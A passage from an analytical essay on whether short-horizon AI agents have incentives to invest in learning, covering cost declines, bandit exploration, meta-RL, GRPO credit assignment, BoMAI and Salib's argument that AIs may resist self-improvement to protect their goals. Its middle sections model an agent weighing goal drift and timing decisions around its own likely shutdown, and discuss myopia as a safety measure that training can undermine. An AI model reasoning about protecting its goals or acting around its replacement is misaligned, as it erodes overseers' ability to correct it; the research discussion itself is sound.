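How quickly an agent loses its advantage depends on the task. Roodman and Bye find that costs fall 66 per cent a quarter when AI first reaches a level of performance, and 32 per cent a quarter two years later. An agent working at the frontier would therefore lose a twofold advantage in about two months, while one doing more established work would keep it for more than five. They caution that their numbers are not exact. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of the fall in costs ranging from about threefold a year on one maths benchmark to 1,000-fold a year at some performance levels. A twofold advantage would last about seven months at the slower rate and just over one month at the faster.

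An agent benefits from this progress only if it can adopt it. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the estimate assumes a user who always looks for the cheapest model, and real users save less because they don't keep switching. For an AI agent, switching may also mean handing its work to a different model, since the release of a cheaper model doesn't change the old one's weights.

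The venture investor Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models a firm that can install an AI system now or wait a year. Suppose installation costs $12,000 and today's system earns $10,000 a year. If next year's system will earn $15,000 and today's system can capture a fifth of the improvement, today's system will earn $11,000 in its second year. Over the two years, installing now brings a profit of $9,000 and waiting brings $3,000. If next year's system will earn $30,000 instead, installing now brings $12,000 and waiting brings $18,000. Faster progress makes both choices more profitable, but waiting gains more because today's system captures only a fifth of the improvement.

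The result reverses if the installed system can capture enough of the improvement. In the second case, the system is worth installing now if it captures more than half. Uncertainty favours waiting, because a firm that waits can decide not to buy if progress is disappointing.

Tewari also considers a third option, a small pilot that teaches the firm how to use AI without committing it to a system. If a $2,000 pilot makes whatever the firm installs next year a fifth more productive, the profit in the second case rises from $18,000 to $22,000. An AI agent could similarly invest in knowledge that will outlast its current tools. Notes about its working environment may help any model that takes over the job, but code that works around one model's weaknesses may be useless to the next.

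### Renting better thinking

An agent can also pay for better thinking each time it needs it. According to Roodman and Bye, in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could answer questions from a test of PhD-level science for an average of $0.30 each. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 each. If an agent could spend $300 learning to answer such questions and then answer them for free, it would break even after 1,000 questions at o3's price, but only after 750,000 at Luna's.

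A long horizon may add little to the payoff from investing if the price of buying answers is falling quickly. An agent that asks 1,000 questions a month at 30 cents each pays $300 a month at first. If the price keeps falling 13-fold a year, all its future bills add up to only about $1,400, so it should not spend $2,000 on learning to answer the questions itself, even if it will be asking them forever.

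Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* asks why anyone would adopt a service now if a better and cheaper one will be available within weeks or months. That prospect is a good reason to delay buying a system that is expensive to install, but a weaker one to delay renting, because the customer can use the rented service in the meantime and lose little by switching.

Renting works less well when the agent needs knowledge that nobody sells. In Tewari's model, a firm can't gain experience with its own data and procedures by waiting for a better AI model. Similarly, an agent has to know enough about its task to ask useful questions and recognize bad answers. Bostrom's exception for agents that can ask an expert applies only if the expert is reliable, and an AI adviser may have goals of its own.

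### Would an AI trust its successor?

The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AI systems have a reason not to improve themselves, because a more capable successor might pursue goals they didn't intend. People have the same worry about building highly capable AI, since capability doesn't guarantee good goals and almost any goal gives a system reasons to protect itself and gather resources. Salib points out that neither reason depends on whether a person or an AI built the system.

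His example is an AI that makes paper clips. If it gives its successor the same goal, but each counts only the paper clips it makes itself, the two compete for metal and the successor is stronger. The AI could avoid this by applying the same reward calculation to both, but the successor might still learn different goals. An AI trained to make paper clips might come to care about bending metal, because that earned it rewards. A successor might find that casting works better and come to care about casting instead. The successor would make more paper clips, but the original would regard it as a failure.

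Such mismatches occur in training. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI learned to open chests where keys were scarce. In a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it didn't need.

An AI that modifies itself faces the same problem as one that builds a separate successor. Salib, commenting on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, argues that an AI whose goals had changed would not want to change back, because it would want to protect its new goals.

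The economist Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, had already built a formal model in which an AI may decline to develop more powerful systems because it could not control them. Salib thinks Gans's assumptions are open to dispute, including the assumption that the AI can't solve *alignment*, the problem of giving a system the goals its maker wants it to have.

Salib's argument allows for an AI that can align its improved version. He considers three abilities an AI might acquire: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the result. What the AI does depends on the order in which it acquires them.

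| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to humans in Salib's initial assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see the risk, align | Improves at first, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see the risk | Improves without stopping | High |
| See the risk, improve, align | Holds off until it can align | Low |
| See the risk, align, improve | Holds off until it can do both | Low |
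| Align, see the risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see the risk | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects easier abilities to come first, which would produce the third order. Most people can understand the risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. There are also many ways to build a more capable system and, as far as anyone knows, few ways to build one that is also aligned. He therefore predicts that AI progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if AI systems can influence it.

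### Replies to Salib

Many improvements don't change an agent's goals. A faster processor runs the same weights, and a script or a better map has no goals. Salib agrees that better hardware is relatively low-risk, although he thinks a mind running many times faster might come to have different priorities. He adds that an AI might have to build a chip factory to get the hardware, which people could notice. An AI that can rent the processor avoids that obstacle. His argument therefore applies mainly to retraining and building successors, and has little bearing on most scripts and notes that agents write during a task.

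An agent that can align its successor has no reason to hold off, a case Salib's table includes. He argues that if alignment were easier than improving AI, people would probably solve it soon too. But the agent needs to solve only its own version of the problem, and a goal that is easy to state and check might be easier to pass on than human values. The agent could also train an improved copy, test it, and delete it if it failed. This works only if the original stays in control during the tests and the copy doesn't hide its goals. Even if the agent succeeds, the successor will share the agent's goals, which may not be the ones people wanted.

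An AI may also improve itself without considering the risk. Salib argues that any AI able to improve itself deliberately would understand enough to recognize it. But a system that can explain the risk, as GPT-4 already could when Salib wrote, may still not take it into account when acting. The agents in the *Hyperagents* experiment rewrote their own code, and the models in METR's speedrun test worked on training another model, because researchers asked them to. Neither experiment directly tests Salib's prediction, since neither was likely to produce a rival to the system doing the work, but both show that improvement can happen without an AI deciding that it wants to improve.

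### Does a longer horizon increase the risk too?

Consider an agent that achieves one unit of its goal each year. An improvement would take effort worth one unit and raise the yearly total to 1.5. There is a probability q that the improved agent will have different goals, in which case the original goal gets nothing from then on. Over T years, the net gain from improving is

T[1.5(1 − q) − 1] − 1.

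If q is 10 per cent, the gain is 0.35T − 1, and the improvement breaks even after just under 3 years. If q is 40 per cent, the gain is −0.1T − 1, a loss of 2 units over 10 years and 11 over 100. A longer horizon multiplies the benefit and the risk equally, so improving can be worthwhile only if q is less than one third, however much time the agent has.

If the harm takes time to appear, a longer horizon can even turn a reason to invest into a reason to decline. Suppose q is 40 per cent again, but a successor with different goals cooperates for five years before it starts pursuing them. An agent with a horizon of less than two years still can't recover its effort. One with a horizon between two and 20 years gains from the improvement, because the early benefits outweigh the later losses it counts. One that looks further ahead than 20 years should decline, because the losses it counts are larger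 than the benefits.

A patient agent also has time to postpone the improvement until it is safer. If ten years of research would completely remove a 10 per cent risk, waiting is worthwhile for an agent with a horizon of more than about 33 years. But waiting helps only if the research succeeds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI laboratory that pauses development to learn how to make its next system safer. If the research achieves nothing, the pause only prolongs the laboratory's exposure to existing dangers.

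For an AI, one of those dangers is replacement. Salib notes that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. Suppose an agent had a 20 per cent chance each year of being shut down, after which its goal would get nothing more. It would run for only about four and a half more years on average, so it should wait no more than about three and a half years to remove that 10 per cent risk, even if it cared about the next thousand years.

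## Do repeated episodes restore the incentive?

Many tasks recur, so a lesson from one episode may be useful in hundreds of later ones. But an agent that cares only about the current episode gains nothing from those later uses. Repetition therefore restores the incentive to invest in better cognition only if the agent also cares about later episodes.

### A known option and an untried one

Suppose an agent chooses between two options once per episode. It knows that the first gives a reward of 0.6. The second gives a fixed reward that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the agent learns what it is the first time it tries the option. The second option's expected reward is 0.5, so trying it lowers the expected reward in the current episode by 0.1.

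If the second option pays less than 0.6, the agent goes back to the first and gains nothing in later episodes. If it pays more, the agent can choose it in every later episode. This happens 40 per cent of the time, and the improvement then averages 0.2, so the expected gain per later episode is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. Making up for the 0.1 loss therefore takes 0.1/0.08 = 1.25 later episodes, so one is too few and two are enough.

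Now let the agent have a discount factor of γ per episode. Over an endless series, trying the second option is worthwhile if

0.08(γ + γ² + γ³ + …) = 0.08γ/(1 − γ) > 0.1,

which requires γ to be greater than 0.1/0.18, or about 0.56. With exactly two later episodes, γ has to be above 0.72. An agent that gives later episodes no weight takes the first option every time, and after a thousand episodes it knows no more about the second than it did at the start.

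*Exploration* is trying an option to learn about it, and *exploitation* is choosing whatever looks best now. People in the horizon task made a similar trade-off, exploring more when they had six choices left than when they had one.

### Three requirements

The later gains depend on three things. The task has to recur, because knowing the second option's reward is useless if the next episode offers different options. The lesson has to persist, in the agent's memory or in a note. And the agent's objective has to include later rewards.

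Let s be the chance that the next episode offers the same two options, and m the chance that the agent still has the result. Like decay in the break-even formula, both multiply the discount factor, so in an endless series the agent should explore only if smγ is above 0.56. If all three numbers are 0.8, each is high enough by itself, but their product is 0.51, so the agent should take the known option. If any of the three is zero, adding more episodes won't make exploration worthwhile.

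In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) tested these requirements by removing each in turn. They trained a small language model to estimate the value of each available action and take the one with the highest estimate, with no bonus for exploring. In one environment, the model chose among three slot machines with fixed but unknown chances of paying out. In the other, it had to find a goal on a grid with holes, and earned more the sooner it arrived. Each block of episodes used the same machines or grid throughout, and the next block used new ones.

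The scores run from 0 for random choices to 1 for an agent that already knows the best ones. For comparison, the table includes Thompson sampling, a standard method that explores by design. It draws a guess at each machine's payoff from its current beliefs and plays the machine with the highest guess.

| Average episodes per block | Slot machines | Slot machines, Thompson sampling | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
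| 30 | 0.704 | 0.614 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.509 | 0.339 | 0.441 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.092 | 0.254 |
| 1 | 0.043 | −0.066 | −0.050 |

Rentschler and Roberts then kept the average block at 30 episodes and reduced the amount of recent history the model could see.

| Tokens of history | Slot machines | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 256 | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 | 0.547 | −0.001 |
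| 32 | −0.052 | not reported |

The model did well on the slot machines unless its memory was very short. It needed much more memory on the grid because each grid episode takes up more tokens.

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration collapses without recurrence or memory. But the scores measure reward, which would fall even if the model kept exploring. Thompson sampling always explores by design, yet its score also drops to about zero when the machines change after every episode. The two tables are therefore better evidence that exploration stops increasing reward than that the model stops exploring.

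### Exploring without a reason to

In the third test, Rentschler and Roberts gave later episodes no weight in training. Surprisingly, the model did about as well on the slot machines as before. Its choices varied widely at first and settled as it gained experience. On the grid, its score fell from 0.670 to 0.408, which is still far better than random.

They attribute this to the model accidentally doing something close to Thompson sampling. A model trained only on immediate reward should learn to predict each machine's average payoff and keep choosing the machine with the best record. But a language model's predictions shift with small details of the history it is given. If these shifts resemble random draws from the range of plausible payoffs, then choosing the machine with the highest predicted payoff amounts to Thompson sampling.

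In the 0.6 example, suppose the agent's guess about the untried option is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The guess will exceed 0.6 in 40 per cent of episodes, so the agent has a 92 per cent chance of trying the option within the first five episodes. Once it has tried the option, it knows the payoff and always picks the better of the two, so later episodes benefit even though the agent gave them no weight.

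On the grid, the value of a move depends on many later moves, so the model's guesses are a poorer substitute for real draws, and giving weight to later episodes helps. Rentschler and Roberts acknowledge that they have not established the mechanism theoretically. They also trained the model on records of random actions, so they supplied the exploration during training. Still, the result casts doubt on the inference that an agent with a short horizon will not learn. Such an agent may explore even when it has no reason to, and even without the selection across episodes that training can unintentionally produce.

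### Training across several attempts

A developer can deliberately train an agent to explore. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains a system over runs of several linked episodes, so that it learns how to learn from the early ones. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language-model agents with a method called LaMer.

In LaMer, the agent gets up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt it writes a reflection on what went wrong, which it can read during the next one, and the run ends at the first success. Ordinary training would credit an action in the first attempt only with the reward that follows in that attempt, g₁. LaMer credits it with

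G = g₁ + γg₂ + γ²g₃,

where g₂ and g₃ are the rewards from the second and third attempts. Jiang and colleagues normally set γ to 0.6. If success is worth 1 and comes only at the end, a failed first attempt that leads to success on the second earns 0.6 instead of nothing, while succeeding straight away still earns the most.

The table compares LaMer with the strongest of several conventional training methods on three kinds of task. Sokoban is a box-pushing puzzle in which the player can see everything. In MineSweeper the mines are hidden, and in Webshop the agent has to find a suitable product in an online shop. The figures are the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

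| Task | Training | One attempt | Two attempts | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | Conventional | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | Conventional | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | Conventional | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

In MineSweeper and Webshop, the LaMer agent does worse on the first attempt and much better by the third, as one would expect if it spends part of the first attempt gathering information. If a user values a success at 1 on the first attempt, γ on the second and γ² on the third, LaMer is the better choice when γ is above about 0.36 in MineSweeper and about 0.33 in Webshop. Both thresholds are lower than the 0.56 in the example, so even a fairly impatient user would do better with the agent that explores.

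Giving more weight to later attempts did not always improve the results. MineSweeper agents did best with γ at about 0.9, but Sokoban and Webshop agents did best at intermediate values such as 0.6. In Sokoban, this may be because nothing is hidden, so a failed attempt reveals less. That doesn't explain the Webshop result, because the agent there has to search for information.

In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found something similar with agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. When they removed the credit that early attempts receive for later success, average accuracy fell from 46.0 to 43.8 per cent. When they instead gave the first two attempts no reward of their own, so that only the later ones counted, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 43.2 per cent on the hardest set of questions and fell on the other seven.

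The 0.6 example suggests why ignoring the rewards from early attempts can backfire. An agent that doesn't count the 0.1 it gives up by trying the second option will try it even with only one episode left to use the result, and will lose 0.02 on average.

The form in which agents keep lessons from earlier attempts also matters. LaMer agents that could read only their own reflections solved 80.5 per cent of MineSweeper tasks within three attempts. Those that could also read the full record of earlier attempts solved 74.4 per cent, and those with only the record solved 69.5 per cent. In Sokoban, agents with only the record solved 34.8 per cent, fewer than conventionally trained agents. Jiang and colleagues suspect that a short reflection gives clearer guidance than the full record.

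The habit of learning from early attempts carried over to unfamiliar tasks. After training on four kinds of household chore in a text-based simulation, LaMer agents succeeded at 81.0 per cent of tasks of a fifth kind and 50.2 per cent of a sixth, compared with 58.1 and 36.0 per cent for conventionally trained agents. LaMer took about twice as long to train with the same number of attempts, because each attempt can't start until the one before it finishes.

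Repetition alone did little in these experiments. The conventionally trained agents also got three attempts, but the extra two added only about two or three percentage points. LaMer differed in which rewards counted in training. Its three attempts could equally be described as one longer episode, so its success isn't evidence that an agent limited to one attempt has a reason to explore.

### A line of agents that each serve themselves

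Now suppose a different agent makes each choice. Each agent cares only about its own payoff and can see what every earlier agent received. If the first of 101 agents tries the second option, it gives up 0.1 and raises the expected payoff of each of the other 100 by 0.08, or 8 in total. It has no reason to do so, and neither does any later agent. Slivkins (2024), in *Exploration and Persuasion*, describes this as a general problem in which the agent that explores bears the loss while the benefits are spread over many later agents. Copies of an AI system that share their notes face the same problem if each values only its own episode.

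Economists have studied how an adviser could persuade such agents to explore without paying them. Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”*, give an example in which the first option pays a fixed amount between −1 and 5, and the second a fixed amount between −5 and 5. The averages are 2 and 0, so the first agent takes the first option. If everyone can see the result, the second agent will try the other option only if the first paid less than 0, which has a one in six chance of happening, and otherwise nobody will ever try it.

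An adviser who keeps the result secret can double the chance of exploration, to one in three, by recommending the second option whenever the first paid less than 1. An agent who receives this advice knows only that the first option paid between −1 and 1. That averages 0, the same as the second option, so the agent has no reason to refuse. The adviser can recommend the second option to later agents even when the first paid more than 1, because they can't tell whether they are testing it or whether an earlier agent has already found it to be better.

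*Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) builds on the same idea, hiding one round of exploration among many rounds of exploitation. Suppose an agent gains 0.2 on average from sound advice and loses 0.1 when the advice is an experiment. Following the advice is then worthwhile as long as fewer than two in three recommendations are experiments.

Kremer and colleagues show that with the best policy, the number of agents who have to explore stays below a fixed limit however long the line is, so the average loss per agent shrinks towards zero as the line grows. They give the example of the navigation app Waze, which sometimes sends a driver down a road because it has no information about that road, but must not do this so often that drivers stop using the app.

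Advice works only if the first option might turn out to pay less than the second is expected to pay. In the 0.6 example it can't, because everyone knows that the first option pays 0.6 and the second pays 0.5 on average, so no recommendation will persuade the first agent to experiment. The next agent can work this out, so it knows that advice to take the second option can't be based on anyone's experience. The adviser also needs to know more than the agents do. *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) notes that the classic results assume the adviser knows everything the agents know, and that agents with outside information require a different approach.

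Payment can work when advice doesn't. In the example, a single payment of slightly more than 0.1 is enough, because one try permanently reveals the second option's payoff to everyone. *Incentivizing Exploration with Linear Contexts and Combinatorial Actions* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion for more complicated choices, where a fixed total payment can be enough however long the series lasts. A user who rewards a myopic agent for writing a script does much the same thing.

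### When selfish choices reveal enough

A sequence of selfish agents will sometimes try the other option without help. If the known option yielded 0.4 instead of 0.6, the first agent would try the other one for its own benefit, and every later agent would know the result.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when greedy choice, which means always choosing what looks best, eventually leads to the best option. It can fail when there is what they call a decoy, an inferior option whose payoff is consistent with its being the best, so that an agent can keep choosing it without discovering the mistake. In the 0.6 example, the known option is a decoy whenever the other pays more. But if the agents know that the two payoffs add up to 1, they can infer from a payoff of 0.6 that the other option pays 0.4, so they have no reason to explore. For problems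 with a finite set of possibilities, Slivkins and colleagues prove that greedy choice reliably succeeds if there are no decoys, but can get stuck on a decoy forever if there is one.

Varied circumstances can also take the place of deliberate exploration. If what works for one user helps predict what will work for another, and users differ enough, then serving each of them well produces information about many options. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) finds that greedy choice does well when there are many options and relatively little time, because agents do some exploring when they drop a disappointing option for their own sake and try another. Fershtman (2024), in *A Robust Wisdom of the Crowd*, identifies the kinds of information that lead short-lived agents to make the socially best choice every time without intervention.

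An AI agent's situation may not be as favourable as these cases. The closest model is probably the one in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026), where each agent makes several choices in a row before the next agent takes over. Such an agent may explore to improve its own later choices, as an AI agent might during a long task. If every agent explores a little and leaves the results to its successors, their combined exploration might be enough.

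Repeated choices can restore the incentive when payoffs are fixed. An agent with three choices in the 0.6 example would try the second option at once, because it would have two choices left to use the result. Noise makes this less reliable. Suppose the second option pays either 1 or nothing, with a chance of paying that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each agent makes four choices. The first agent still tries it, since doing so raises its expected total from 2.40 to 2.43. If it gets nothing, its estimate of the option falls from one half to one third. Neither it nor any agent after it will try the option again, because four choices are too few to make another try worthwhile. Even if the option really pays 90 per cent of the time, this will happen in one in ten lines of agents, and every later agent in those lines will lose an average of 0.3 per choice.

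Banihashem and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is typical. With two noisy options and a small cost for each try, agents have a positive probability of giving up on the better option after a limited number of tries, however long an episode is. The expected loss then grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Their proof's lower bound on this probability shrinks exponentially with episode length, so longer episodes may make failure much rarer, but how the true probability changes is an open question.

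### Caring about one's successors

The agents in these models ignore everyone who comes after them. In *Are Government Bonds Net Wealth?*, the economist Robert Barro (1974) showed how much changes if people care about their descendants. He considered a government that borrows now and leaves a later generation to repay the debt through taxes. People who cared only about their own lifetimes would feel richer and spend more. But parents who leave money to their children can save the windfall and add it to the inheritance, which lets the children pay the tax. Barro found that finite lives make no difference to how people value the future taxes, as long as an unbroken chain of gifts, from parents to children or from children to parents, connects the generations.

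The same reasoning applies to the line of agents. Let u₁ be the first agent's own payoff and W₁ everything it cares about, and let each agent give its successor's concerns a weight a. Then

W₁ = u₁ + aW₂ = u₁ + au₂ + a²W₃ = u₁ + au₂ + a²u₃ + …

A single long-lived agent with a discount factor of a would maximize this same sum. In an endless line of agents, the first therefore tries the second option if a is above 0.56, even though it makes only one choice.

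The result depends on what each agent cares about. If the first agent values only the second agent's own payoff, and not what the second agent cares about, it counts a gain of at most 0.08 and declines to explore. A single selfish agent in the line also shrinks the total, because the first agent then counts no gains to anyone after the selfish one. If the third agent is selfish, the first counts the gains to only two successors and needs an a above 0.72 to explore.

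A short-lived agent that cares about its successors therefore has a long horizon. This defeats the purpose of making the agent myopic for safety, since it would again have a stake in what happens after its episode ends.

### Exploration from outside the agent

A developer can instead leave the agent's horizon alone and arrange the exploration separately. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed a theoretical system called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) that works this way. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It chooses actions to maximize its reward in the current episode, which ends when the operator opens the door. By the time BoMAI could affect the outside world, it has already received all the reward it was maximizing, so gaining power there would not increase that reward.

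Such an agent has no reason to sacrifice reward in one episode to learn something for the next. Cohen and colleagues therefore hand some episodes to a human mentor, who chooses every action while BoMAI observes the results. The probability of this is

p = min(1, η × IG),

where IG is the *expected information gain*, a measure of how much BoMAI's beliefs about the world and the mentor are likely to change, and η is a constant that the designer sets. If η is 0.5 and the expected gain is 0.4, the mentor takes over with a probability of 20 per cent. Once the expected gain has fallen to 0.02, the probability is 1 per cent. BoMAI doesn't weigh this against its reward, because the rule is part of the design and not something it chooses.

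Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of exploring approaches zero, since BoMAI starts with only a finite amount to learn. They also prove that, in the long run, BoMAI earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would. The proofs assume that BoMAI gives some initial probability to the true description of the world and of the mentor's behaviour. To meet that assumption, it would have to consider an enormous range of possible worlds, so nobody could run it in practice.

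The rule also differs from the break-even calculation in that it depends on how much there is to learn, regardless of what that knowledge is worth or how many episodes remain in which to use it. BoMAI may therefore hand over an episode to learn something useless.

In the 0.6 example, BoMAI would take the known option in every episode it controlled. If the mentor once tried the other option and it paid 0.9, BoMAI would choose that one from then on, though it never had a reason to look for it. Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to far outperform its mentor because it would draw every possible inference from what it observes, but their theorem guarantees only that it does at least as well. If the mentor also takes the 0.6 every time, BoMAI can do the same forever and still satisfy the theorem.

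## Do shared weights restore the incentive?

Every copy of a language model runs on the same weights, so when training changes the weights, it affects all later copies. According to NVIDIA's *Mastering Agentic Techniques*, the company trained its Nemotron 3 Super on about 1.2 million attempts at tasks from 37 datasets. A method that worked in one of those attempts could improve all the later ones, even if the copy that found it cared only about its own score. It is less clear whether training would also reinforce a copy that gives up some of its own reward to help later copies.

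### How training collects lessons from selfish copies

In a common training method called *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a model attempts the same task several times. The method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then adjusts the weights to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

An agent that cares about only one episode has no reason to give up a known reward of 0.6 to try an option that yields 0.5 on average. But a model's outputs are partly random, so it may pick the untried option in, say, one attempt in ten. If that option yields 0.9, the average reward is 0.63. Attempts that use the new option are 0.27 above average and the others are 0.03 below, so training shifts the model towards the new option. The exploration comes from random variation, and the developer pays for the attempts that fail.

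Evolutionary game theory describes the same process with equations called replicator dynamics, in which strategies spread if they do better than average. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that standard learning rules turn into these equations as the size of each update shrinks towards zero. If x is the share of attempts that use a method and f is the method's advantage in reward, then, with time measured in suitable units,

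dx/dt = x(1 − x)f.

The odds of using the method, x/(1 − x), then grow exponentially. If each update raises the odds by 10 per cent, a method used in 1 per cent of attempts at the start is used in half of them after 49 updates. With 128 attempts per update, that takes about 6,300 attempts.

If the model never shows a behaviour before training, it won't learn it, because training can reinforce only what the model already does at least occasionally. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how behaviours change in training, based on how common each behaviour is beforehand and its advantage under the reward function. A related equation predicted the gains in reward across 318 training runs, with a correlation of 0.79.

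### Paying 5 so that 20 later copies gain 1

Suppose a copy normally earns a reward of 10 per episode. It can spend part of an episode writing a note for later copies, which lowers its own reward to 5 but raises the reward of each of the next 20 copies by 1. The copies' total reward rises by 20 − 5 = 15.

If the model attempts a task eight times and writes the note in one attempt, the average reward is (5 + 7 × 10)/8 = 9.375. The attempt with the note is 4.375 below average and the others are 0.625 above, so training makes the model less likely to write notes.

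The later gains don't correct this. When later copies attempt a task, all eight attempts can use the note, so each earns 1 more whether or not it writes a note of its own. The group's average also rises by 1, and the differences between attempts stay the same.

If every copy wrote a note, each would give up 5 and benefit from 20 earlier notes, for a reward of 25. If none did, each would earn 10. This kind of training still moves the model's reward from 25 towards 10, because an attempt that skips the note always scores 5 more than one that writes it.

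The outcome changes if the training method credits later gains to the episode that produced them, as methods that deliberately link episodes do. With full credit, the attempt with the note scores 5 + 20 = 25, while the others score 10. Partial credit also changes the outcome if it covers more than a quarter of the later gains.

A grader can also reward the investment directly, as a user can reward a myopic agent for writing a script. If a good note earned 6 extra points, the attempt that produced it would score 11, and training would favour writing notes.

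### Investment as a side effect

Training can also make a behaviour more common without rewarding it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of some trait in an output, and let ω be the output's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait, T, changes by

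ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs].

The second term covers changes in the trait score of a given output. It is zero for a trait like note-writing, because an output either contains a note or doesn't. The first term is the covariance between having the trait and becoming more likely. If one attempt in eight contains a note and an update multiplies the probability of such attempts by 0.6, the covariance is 0.6/8 − 1/8 = −0.05, and the share of attempts with notes falls from 12.5 to 7.5 per cent.

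The covariance is positive if copies that write notes also tend to do something else that earns reward. Suppose writing a note lowers a copy's score by 5 points, but the copies that write notes are also more careful, which earns them an extra 7. They score 12 while the others score 10, so notes become more common.

Soubki and colleagues produced a similar effect in a small language model trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint suggesting an answer, but the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. After training with hints that were right at least half the time, the model followed almost every wrong hint in testing.

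A habit of helping later copies could spread in the same way, but further training could erode it. A careful attempt that skipped the note would score 17, so once such attempts appeared, training would favour them over attempts with notes.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Whether training favours the note depends on which later rewards the training method credits to the copy that wrote it. Those rewards may cover a different period from what the developer calls an episode, so Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of the word. The *intuitive episode* is the natural unit that a developer rewards, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The *incentivized episode* is the period over which training directly pressures a model to optimize. It can be much shorter than the training run but not longer, because no update can depend on something that hasn't happened yet.

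In the example, the intuitive episode is one copy's task, and under ordinary GRPO the incentivized episode is the same length. If the training method instead credits later gains to the copy that wrote the note, the incentivized episode covers all 21 tasks, whatever the developer calls them.

The two can also differ without anyone intending it. A language model produces text one token at a time, but as Carlsmith understands it, standard training also rewards the model for computation at one token that helps it predict later ones. If so, a developer who calls each prediction an episode would be wrong to conclude that the model has no incentive to look further ahead.

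Carlsmith advises looking closely at how a training method assigns credit, and then testing it. His test case is an agent that each day can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. He tentatively thinks simple methods favour taking the 1 point, even though giving earns more reward overall, because they adjust each day's behaviour using only that day's reward.

### A prisoner's dilemma against an earlier self

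Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ran a test of this kind in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their agent chooses to cooperate or defect at each step, and its reward depends on both that choice and its previous one, which it can't see.

| Previous choice | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defect | −1 | −0.5 |

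Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues made the agent's training myopic by setting the discount factor to zero.

Agents trained with a simple policy-gradient method, which makes rewarded actions more likely, almost always learned to defect. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of selection called *population-based training*. Many agents learn in parallel, and after a set number of steps the loop replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. It also randomly varies settings such as the learning rate.

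The rewards were unchanged and each agent's own training remained myopic, but agents now often learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues varied the population from 10 to 1,000 agents and found that cooperation was more common in large populations and when the loop intervened more often.

They give two explanations. One is that the outer loop can select for results over a longer period than the inner training does. To test this, they replaced the outer loop with one that maximized the total reward over several steps. Agents again learned to cooperate, but not when the new loop counted only one step's reward.

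However, population-based training produced cooperation even when it intervened after every step. The other explanation is that an agent's current reward partly reflects its own earlier actions. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting earns 0.5 once and −0.5 on every later step, while steady cooperators earn 0. The loop is then likely to replace the defector, even though it uses rewards from only one step at a time.

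This second effect can occur without any outer loop. Q-learning, another training method, estimates the average reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected last time, the estimates would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent that tends to repeat its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. This can pull the two estimates together, and the agent may then keep cooperating.

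In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning agents cooperated most of the time, and much longer runs showed the same behaviour. This happened only when Krueger and colleagues gave the agent an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as if it had just cooperated; otherwise, agents always learned to defect. The result shows that a discount factor of zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but not that such failures are common.

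### Selecting whole models

An outer loop could also favour the notes in the 5-for-20 example. Suppose a developer trains two models, one whose copies always write notes and one whose copies never do. The first averages 25 per episode and the second 10, so a developer who keeps the higher-scoring model will keep the one that writes notes.

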